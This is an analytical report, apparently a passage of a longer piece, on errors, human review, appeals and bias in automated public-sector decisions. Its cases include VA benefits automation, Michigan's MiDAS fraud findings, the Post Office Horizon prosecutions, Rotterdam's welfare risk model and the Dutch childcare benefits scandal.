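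Congress was not fully informed either. The PACT Act of 2022 required VA to submit a plan for modernising its computer systems and to describe how it would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". VA did not disclose in either the plan of March 2023 or its supplement of December 2024 that software was granting some death benefits with no human involved. VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational, not binding, but even if they were right, that doesn't explain why VA left the practice out. In July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*, a VA official told a House subcommittee that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". This is compatible with the audit, because death benefits for survivors are a separate kind of claim, but a listener could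 easily have missed the distinction.

That same month, VA OIG accepted that VA had revised the checklist and consulted its lawyers about the plan. The OIG's main recommendation, to make the automated decisions comply with the law, was still open in August 2026.

The audit did not examine a matching sample of human decisions, so it cannot show that the software was worse than the officials it replaced. VA's human work also has serious problems. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) concerns an official whose job was to make the final check for mistakes. Task & Purpose reports that quality reviewers had looked at less than 1% of this person's work. An inspector general's review described by the American Legion Department of California found that claims processors made at least one error in about 34% of cases where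 VA proposed or completed a cut to a veteran's disability pay.

Officials can't always trace an error once it is found. In another audit, VA OIG (2025) found faults in a calculator that VA staff used to work out some disability payments. Officials could not determine what had caused the errors or when they began, because VA had converted the calculator's rules to a new version in 2023 and no longer had the old one to compare. An agency that overwrites its rules may be unable to identify the people affected by an error, as the Australian government was able to do after Robodebt.

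### Faster claims and a disputed error rate

For ordinary disability claims, VA's software gathers and summarises evidence, and an official makes the decision. A VA official told Congress in April 2026 that the average claim took 81 days, down from 141 in January 2025, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). The backlog had fallen below 100,000 claims for the first time since 2020. For somebody who is ill and cannot work, waiting two months less is a real benefit, and a fair assessment of automation has to include it alongside the errors. The War Horse attributes the improvement to earlier hiring and a lot of overtime as well as automation.

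The accuracy rate depends on whether one counts individual issues or whole claims. VA reported 94% accuracy for individual issues, such as a bad knee or hearing loss, while 83.31% of whole claims had no errors. Both figures can be right because a claim can contain several issues. If each issue has a 94% chance of being decided correctly, and mistakes are independent, a claim with three issues has a 0.94³, or about 83%, chance of being entirely correct. VA officials prefer the figure for issues because it shows where the mistakes are, but a veteran with one wrong issue out of three may care more about the figure for whole claims.

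VA employees said an automated tool meant to speed up reviews makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, according to *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, November 2026), an investigation from the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, had similarly told The War Horse earlier that the summary tool was "really hit or miss" and that he often had to find what it had overlooked.

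Whether errors have soared depends partly on the starting point. By VA's measure, accuracy was close to 97% in spring 2022, fell to 90% by the end of 2024 or soon after, and had recovered to about 94% by spring 2026. VA's target is 98%, which it has missed for more than a decade. Accuracy fell as VA hired some 10,000 new claims processors, who needed training, so automation may not have been the main cause. Katz reports that the number of pending requests to have a decision reviewed has doubled since January 2025. But VA says the share of decisions people appeal has stayed at around 11%. If so, part of the increase may come from VA deciding more claims.

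VA's measure also depends on its own reviewers, who check three to five claims from each rater every month. Derek Debus, a lawyer for veterans, compares this to "police officers investigating themselves" and would rather count successful appeals, though that would leave out everyone who never appeals. The staff accounts are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes that people then have to catch. But an independent comparison of similar claims decided with and without the tool would be needed to establish whether it leads to more wrong decisions for veterans.

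### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, even false accusations of fraud took almost two years to stop. In October 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' records with employers' and could find a person guilty of fraud without human involvement. When the records conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using after finding work. It could treat a failure to reply as a sign of guilt. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

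The agency ended the fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud cases. It concluded that 85% of about 40,200 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the staff helped. An error rate of 44% is still very poor for a process that involved staff. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

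Many people accused of fraud first learned of the finding when the state took their money, often after the deadline to appeal had passed. Their failure to appeal could then look like acceptance. An agency that expects to find fraud also has little reason to be alarmed when its new software flags many cases.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

British law made some errors even harder to expose. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases connected with Horizon, most of them brought by the Post Office itself. Sub-postmasters who reported unexplained shortfalls often heard that nobody else was having trouble, so each case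 looked isolated to the person involved.

Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. The courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. Sub-postmasters found this almost impossible to rebut because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more of these records before her trial in 2010 and did not get them. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

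The presumption that a computer is working correctly runs into the same base-rate problem as a fraud test, even though most computers do work most of the time. If 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software is right 99.9% of the time, it will produce 120 false results a year. If these all appear as shortfalls, and dishonest staff cause another 120, half of the shortfalls that investigators see come from software errors.

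In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that its early version was "not remotely robust". Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, but left the presumption in place. From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. A new rule would need to cover a system like Horizon without forcing prosecutors to call an expert witness for every text message and digital photograph. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented sub-postmasters, and a group of lawyers and computer scientists have suggested that anyone relying on a system's records should first have to disclose its known faults. Under such a rule, Misra's lawyers could have seen what had gone wrong in other branches before the trial.

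## Do human reviewers and appeals catch the mistakes?

Governments usually respond to worries about automated decisions by promising that a person can overrule the software. A reviewer is most useful when they know something about the case that the software doesn't. But some reviewers approve everything they see, and others overturn correct decisions.

### How review can add errors

A reviewer who catches most of a system's errors can still leave more errors than there were before. Suppose a system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions but also overturns 4% of the 9,500 correct ones, the review removes 300 errors and adds 380, leaving 580.

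If a share *e* of the machine's decisions are wrong, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *w* of the right ones, review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In this example, *w* has to be below about 3.2%. If the machine were wrong only 1% of the time, *w* would have to be below about 0.6%. Review is harder to do well when the software is good. Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert, since at a 1% error rate someone who approves every file will be right 99 times out of 100. This calculation treats all errors as equal, but a reviewer who prevents a few evictions may be worth having even if they delay many other cases.

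Human reviewers can trust a machine too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of automation bias. In errors of omission, people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and in errors of commission, they follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make both more likely. In algorithm aversion, people who have seen a machine make mistakes tend to ignore its good advice as well.

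Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. An official might accept a warning about an immigrant's application but look for reasons to dismiss the same warning about someone else's. This is hard to detect in any single case because good reviewers also follow some recommendations and reject others.

### Experiments with civil servants, recruiters and lenders

In 2023, two political scientists published three experiments from the Netherlands that tested for automation bias and selective adherence. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result,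 but participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and if it's right, the effect may wear off. The experiments also compared one adviser with another, so people could have trusted both too much without the experiments detecting it.

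The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether professionals correct a discriminatory system, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Acting as applicants, 528 members of the public did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. In summer 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and the rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on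 it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Professionals working without AI had somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also made them discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. But even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

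So reviewers can often reject a machine's advice and still absorb its bias. The stakes were only a few euros, and real recruiters also have interviews and references to go on, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But participants said in follow-up interviews that they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and real jobs would presumably strengthen that tendency. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

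### What child-protection workers corrected

Real child-protection workers have done better. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that uses public records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home or reported again. The tool labels the reports with the highest removal risk "mandatory" investigations, but staff can still close them if a supervisor agrees.

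A technical fault then produced wrong scores in some cases, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to compare the score staff saw with the one the model should have given. Staff investigated 66% of the reports the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they opened a case for more than half of the children whose scores were too low and for 15% of the rest, so the staff had probably noticed real signs of trouble.

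This is good evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes, though the staff still investigated most of the families wrongly labelled mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff succeeded because they knew what the caller had said, could look up the underlying records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. Somebody hired afterwards might never develop the same skill.

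The workers' decisions also had a narrower racial gap than the tool's scores. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) used corrected data from the county to recalculate the number of children that staff investigated when they had a choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
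| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff therefore cut the gap the tool would have produced by more than half, but only to roughly its level before the county bought the tool. The estimate for the tool alone assumes that the county would have investigated every child with a high score, which is more children than staff actually investigated. This inflates the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the two groups also fell, from about 1.36 to 1.16. It's unclear from these figures whether staff or the tool assessed risk more accurately. The tool was ahead by 4.5 points in the original data and behind by 2 points in the corrected data.

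*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another American county, gives stronger evidence because it measured what happened to the children. The trial covered 4,681 reported families. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate, and for a randomly chosen group they could also consult a risk score. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before.

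The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and had more time to discuss what had changed. The biggest gains came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have done. Nobody tested this directly, because the county could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself. The workers also investigated low-scoring Black children less often than before, with no detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

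### Does a human reviewer make a bad system respectable?

Ben Green, the best-known critic of human oversight, thinks that requiring it can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

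Green argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override risk scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release, and they do this more often when the defendant is Black. Explaining the software's output doesn't reliably help, since it can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

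Green therefore argues that having a human reviewer lets politicians approve flawed software they would otherwise have rejected. When the software harms somebody, the blame falls on a front-line official instead of on the managers who bought it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and the judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes. Green says an agency should fix or stop using a system that needs frequent overrides.

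The child-protection studies are the best evidence against the first part of this argument. Green knew of the Allegheny finding and treated it as an exception, which was fair in 2021, but the later trial makes it harder to dismiss. The workers in that trial had information that the algorithm lacked, talked cases over with colleagues and had real freedom to disagree with it. Many officials who review automated decisions have none of these advantages. Both results can therefore be right, and a policy that requires only "a human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of review.

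The second part of Green's argument is stronger. Green would let government agencies use an algorithm only after they justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and win public approval. Grimon and Mills have produced the kind of evidence Green asks for. But agencies would write the justifications themselves and could leave out awkward facts, as VA did when it told Congress about its automation plans. Blocking a flawed system also leaves the old human process in place, which might be worse.

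### Rubber-stamping without any AI

A reviewer can be useless even when no machine is involved. VA OIG found that one VA official in Philadelphia, whose final checks on benefit claims went almost unexamined, authorised about 85,300 claims in three years, some 19 times the national average for the post. The official spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, while colleagues elsewhere took about 21. At the colleagues' pace, the same claims would have taken nearly 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work.

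The inspector general examined 32 of the official's decisions from the first half of 2024 and found at least one error in 27 of them. From this it estimated that 84% of about 15,600 decisions had an error, and that these errors led to at least $2.2 million in improper payments. Many of the errors were procedural and did not affect anyone's benefits, and it had no matching sample from slower officials. But the inspector general concluded that some errors probably happened because the official had not opened the necessary documents.

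Managers knew how fast the official was working. In October 2023, one district director called the speed "definitely a red flag" and described the method as "Y and fly", meaning that the person authorises the award without reading the file. The Philadelphia office defended the official, who was contributing more than 35% of its target for completed claims. That target counted towards the performance rating of the office's director. The office set a limit of eight to ten authorisations an hour, but this left six to eight minutes for each and did not show whether the official was reading the documents. Two internal analyses in 2024 confirmed that the pace was abnormal, but neither recommended any action.

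*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight (2024)* proposes that effective reviewers need four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own actions, and the intention to prevent harm. The Philadelphia official had the power and could open every file, but the office rewarded speed, and no rule about human involvement would have changed that. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, treats working conditions as part of oversight and warns against assuming that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

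Automation could put every reviewer under this kind of pressure. Checking Robodebt's 20,000 notifications a week at 21 minutes each would have taken 175 people working full time and cancelled much of the saving that makes automation attractive. An agency could instead have a smaller team examine a random sample thoroughly, but that protects people outside the sample only if the agency corrects the rule behind any error it finds.

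AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, leave reviewers even less time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways to supervise them: auditing afterwards, monitoring during the work, and setting the task and permissions beforehand. All three are necessary, but each has limits. For example, an audit can reconstruct how an agent deleted a file, but only after the file is gone.

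### What European and British law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, the person has explicitly agreed to, or a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

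The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could add a reviewer who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed it in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In February 2025 it added that people can demand an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them.

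The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Developers have to build these systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use them have to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unusually for a law, the Act names automation bias, and developers are expected to help overseers stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of this provision. Awareness may not achieve much. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

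These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties for such uses until December 2027. On that timetable, a benefits agency in December 2026 has to follow the GDPR but not yet the AI Act's rules on overseers.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened Britain's version of the GDPR. Its provisions on automated decisions, which took effect in February 2026, allow organisations to make most significant decisions without human involvement as long as they tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Human involvement has to be "meaningful" for a decision to fall outside these rules.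 Britain now relies more on people to challenge a decision after it has affected them, and Green objects that many lack the means or the knowledge to do so.

### What makes an appeal work

An appeal corrects a mistake only if several steps succeed. Suppose 80% of wrongly refused people receive the letter, half of those realise the decision is wrong, 40% of those appeal in time, and the reviewer corrects 70% of their cases. Appeals would then correct only 11% of the mistakes. A perfect reviewer would raise that share to only 16%. If the letter explained the decision clearly enough for every recipient to recognise the mistake, the share would rise to 22%.

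Notice was the first thing to fail in Michigan's fraud cases. Notices have to give reasons specific enough to check. "Your income was too high" gives a claimant little to check, whereas "we counted A$1,000 in each fortnight from July to June" would have let many of Robodebt's victims see the mistake at once. Claimants also need time to find old payslips or a doctor's letter, and money to live on while they wait. If the agency stops the payment during the appeal, people without savings may give up even when they are right.

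Reviewers also need evidence that the original decision did not use, because a summary written by the same software may contain the same error. In Allegheny County the staff had the phone call, and in an appeal the claimant can often supply the missing facts, which is a good reason to let claimants speak to a person. Reviewers need records of the system itself too, which Horizon's victims struggled to get. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and successive versions. Such a dossier would preserve information like the VA's lost calculator rules. Caputo would also have courts defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, and treat a large enough change to a model as a change to the rule it applies. Caputo expects AI to help courts and the public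 question long technical records, which raises the separate problem of AI systems checking other AI systems.

Even a good right of appeal may not reassure the people who would need it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human decision on a benefit claim and getting a faster one from an AI with a 5–30% higher risk of wrongful refusal. People on benefits were more reluctant to choose the AI than other participants were. Telling some British participants that they could hypothetically appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly. A real appeal system that people have seen work might raise it more. But people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how far recipients would trust the AI, even when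 they were paid for accurate guesses, and the officials who design appeals could easily make the same mistake.

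## How does bias get into a system that nobody meant to be unfair?

The European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders used an AI that was deliberately biased. Most agencies don't want a biased system, and many would break the law by using one. But a model can pick up bias from the records it learns from, the facts it uses about people, the outcome its makers chose for it to predict, and the effects of its own earlier decisions.

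Bias here means treating members of one group worse than others without a good reason. Unequal results are not always biased. For example, a state should pay more in pensions to the old than to the young.

### Learning from prejudiced records

A model that learns from past cases needs a label for each case, such as "fraud" or "no fraud", which its makers treat as the correct answer. The label usually records what an official concluded, which may differ from what the person did.

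Officials might receive the same form, with the same missing signature, from 1,000 people in each of two ethnic groups. If they record fraud in 300 cases from the first group and 100 from the second, and put the rest down to carelessness, a model that learns from these records will rate the first group as three times as risky, although the two groups behaved identically. The model would pass the usual test on records kept out of its training data, because the same officials wrote those records too. Training it on more of their records would only make it reproduce their habits more precisely.

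The Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism examined government profiling in *Principes voor profilering* (2026). It reports that the historical data behind predictive models already reflect earlier selective checks and discrimination, so profiling can reinforce existing inequalities.

### Proxies in Rotterdam's welfare model

Deleting ethnicity from the data does little good if other facts about a person reveal it. Suppose 2,000 of a city's 10,000 welfare recipients belong to an ethnic minority, and 60% of them speak poor Dutch, compared with 5% of the other 8,000. A model that flags everyone with poor Dutch would flag 1,200 people from the minority and 400 others. Three-quarters of the people flagged would belong to the minority, and a minority recipient would be 12 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else.

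Rotterdam used language in this way. From 2017 to 2021 the city ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture, and in a typical year it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code from the city, along with training data that the city had refused to release but included by accident. The model combined 500 decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it by asking up to nine questions about a person. It used 315 facts about each recipient, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance.

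A person's score went up for having poor Dutch, being young, being a woman, having children, sharing a home or being short of money. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an independent body that advises the government, has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Some of the other factors come close to describing who needs welfare.

To see the effect of gender alone, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and compared the scores. This is a good way to find out whether a model uses gender directly, but it can't find proxies. An auditor can't switch people's ethnicity if the data have no column for it, and comparing only people with equally good Dutch removes the difference that produces the bias. The journalists therefore also compared the scores that real groups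 received.

They could not establish whether the high-scoring groups broke the rules more often, because the city would not release those results. But according to the city's internal documents, the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found a violation in 10% of cases, the model's checks would find one in about 15%, and about 850 of every 1,000 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the performance data for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, since a 50% improvement would noticeably reduce the cost of finding each violation, but it is a small gain for checks in which investigators reportedly went through people's laundry and counted their toothbrushes.

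The model's code included a test for groups over-represented among the high scores, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it. The city suspended the model in 2021 after its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer one.

Proxies can seem even more neutral than language. DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home had really moved out. It chose whom to check partly by age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. Students with a migration background were more likely to be checked, and in 2024 DUO apologised for indirect discrimination.

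### Predicting the wrong thing

Even with accurate records and no obvious proxies, a model can be unfair because its makers chose the wrong outcome to predict. The best-known example comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that picked out patients with complicated needs for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that care costs more for sicker people.

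But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients with the top 3% of scores, who qualified for the programme automatically, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of this group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

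The software predicted costs about equally well for both races, so its makers could have tested its accuracy thoroughly and found nothing wrong. A more powerful model would have had the same problem, because it would only have predicted the same costs more accurately. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers instead changed the target, trying a version that predicted both health and cost, and the measured bias fell by 84%.

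Rotterdam's model also had a flawed target, because the city's "fraud" label covered accidental violations as well as deliberate ones. A model with that target will partly predict who has trouble with forms, which is more common among people who read Dutch badly. Identifying them may be useful, but an agency that knew it was predicting confusion would probably offer translation help before opening an investigation.

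### How checks confirm themselves

A model's decisions also shape the data for the next model. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people, and 10% of each group have made an error on their forms. An agency can make only 100 checks and, because of an old hunch, makes 80 of them in the first group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks | 80 | 20 |
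| Errors found | 8 | 2 |
| Known errors per 10,000 people | 8 | 2 |
| Errors found per check | 10% | 10% |

Four in five known errors are now in the first group. If next year's model treats everyone without a known error as honest, it will rate the first group as four times as risky as the second. An agency that divides its checks in proportion to known errors will again make 80 checks in the first group, find about eight errors, and see its hunch confirmed every year. An agency that sends all 100 checks to the group rated riskier will do worse, because it will find about ten errors there and none in the second group, and will have no way to discover its mistake.

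The last row of the table corrects for the difference in checking by dividing each group's known errors by the number of checks. Known errors depend on the true error rate multiplied by the share of people checked, so the division recovers the true rate, here 10% for both groups. This works only if the agency chooses people at random within each group and checks both groups equally thoroughly. If home visits in the first group uncover 90% of errors while a quick look at the paperwork in the second uncovers half, the rates will appear to be 9% and 5%.

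Rotterdam avoided the crudest version of this mistake by training its model only on people it had already investigated. But the city had chosen those people for its own reasons, and they did not represent welfare recipients as a whole.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. In 2013 it adopted a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes. The model scored applications and renewals for the risk that they were inaccurate, and the authority used the scores to decide which parents an official should check. The model was partly self-learning, so it could change how it scored people without a programmer changing the code. One of the inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without it received higher risk scores. The officials who took over a case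 could not see what had produced the score.

The authority suspended benefits for the parents it selected and asked them for more evidence, but often refused to tell them what was missing. It treated small mistakes, such as an unsigned childcare contract or a late payment, as signs of fraud. Parents then had to repay large sums immediately and in full. Some lost their jobs or their homes, and some marriages broke up.

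Amnesty International says tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused. News reports in early 2021 commonly put the number at about 26,000 families. By the end of 2023, more than 60,000 parents had applied for compensation, though not all of them were victims. The affair became public in 2018. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published the report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

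The Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application for the benefit from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to face some kind of supervision. The gap was much wider for the model, which in 2014 was eight times as likely to select people of foreign descent for further checks. They were also seven times as likely in 2014, and five times as likely in 2018, to receive the label "intentional/gross negligence", which usually meant repaying the entire benefit whether or not they could afford it. The institute concluded that there was enough reason to suspect discrimination for the tax authority to have to disprove it in each case, whereas parents had previously spent years trying to prove their innocence.

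It's doubtful whether this case counts as unintended bias. Amnesty International argues that the use of nationality reveals an assumption that people of some nationalities are more likely to cheat. Someone may instead have fed in every available fact without considering whether each one belonged, but that would have been careless with a fact as sensitive as nationality. Removing nationality might not have been enough, either. Lighthouse Reports notes that critics also objected to the model's use of income, which can act as a proxy.

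### What the model did and what people did

The model only helped choose whom to check, although the scandal has become a standard warning about algorithms. Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role remains unclear, and Amnesty International does not attribute all of the harm to it.

The consequences were so severe because of how the authorities read the law. A parent who could not show that they had paid their full contribution to the childcare could lose the benefit for the entire year. Someone with a benefit of €10,000 who was €200 short on their contribution might have to repay all of it. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading until October 2019.

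Dutch politicians had asked for a tough approach to benefit fraud. Governments had been tightening the rules since the 1980s, and in 2013 there was an outcry over Bulgarian gangs that had collected Dutch benefits. The tax authority also had to show that the money it recovered from alleged fraudsters covered the cost of its fraud detection. Amnesty International points out that this gave it a reason to recover as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

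Officials applied the negligence label, withheld explanations and obstructed legal proceedings. Whistle-blowers, lawyers, journalists and the National Ombudsman raised the alarm, but the authorities failed to act.

Officials' own judgements probably contributed to the sevenfold gap in the negligence label, though the institute's figures don't separate their share of the discrimination from the model's. The model alone could have produced roughly that gap if it selected people of foreign descent eight times as often and officials then treated everybody alike. But parents also came under suspicion in other ways, as when officials sometimes stopped the benefits of everyone who used a particular childminding agency. Across all kinds of supervision, the gap was at most about twofold, which is too small to explain the gap in the label.

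The model did much to determine which families suffered, but the law and the officials determined how severe the harm was. If the authority had chosen parents at random and kept the same repayment rules, it would still have ruined families, though fewer of them would have been immigrants. If it had kept the biased model but reclaimed only the €200, people of foreign descent would have faced an insulting amount of extra paperwork, but few would have lost their homes.

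### How one wrong decision leads to another

A biased decision can harm people long after the case is closed. A family that has to pay €10,000 at once may fall behind on its rent, move in with relatives and run up other debts. In Rotterdam's model, money problems and a shared home both raised a person's risk score. If such a family later applied for welfare in Rotterdam, the damage from the first accusation could help trigger a second investigation.

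By then the higher score might be accurate. People who are in debt and have just moved house may well miss more letters and deadlines than they used to. An auditor who tested the second model would find that it predicted errors correctly, and would have no reason to ask how the family got into debt.

The accusation also spreads through records. The Dutch tax authority kept a register of suspected fraud that contained about 270,000 people before it shut the register down in 2020. An entry in a file like this can influence an official who has never heard of the model that first raised the suspicion. If another agency uses the entry as a label in its training data, the next model learns to associate people like this family with fraud.

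The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme calls the effect of profiling by several agencies cumulative. Each agency may judge its own checks to be modest, but several often profile the same groups, in areas as different as social security and law enforcement. If five agencies each have a 10% chance of checking a person in a given year, that person has about a 41% chance of being checked at least once. For someone with a 2% chance at each agency, the total is just under 10%, and no single agency would see the difference between the two totals.

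Compensation repairs only part of this harm. It can clear a debt, but it can't restore a career or correct a suspicion that has already spread to other files. In January 2021 the Dutch cabinet announced a fixed payment for victims. Amnesty International criticised the payment for ignoring individual circumstances and offering no effective redress for the discrimination itself.

### The advice to stop profiling

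In 2021 Amnesty International asked for a ban on using nationality, ethnicity or their proxies to score people for fraud. *Discriminatie doorbreken*, the final report of the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, published on 8 June 2026, goes further. It advises public bodies to stop all current and planned data-driven profiling for fraud control, and to check people at random or check everyone instead. The commission still wants more data collected to measure inequality, provided that people consent.

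The report allows an exception if the government can guarantee that profiling works better than other methods and has no direct or indirect discriminatory effects. Read strictly, this is close to a total ban, because almost anything that predicts errors will also be more common in some groups than in others. But the report defines discrimination partly as causing an *unjustified* disadvantage, so a government might argue that it has a good enough reason for some unequal effects.

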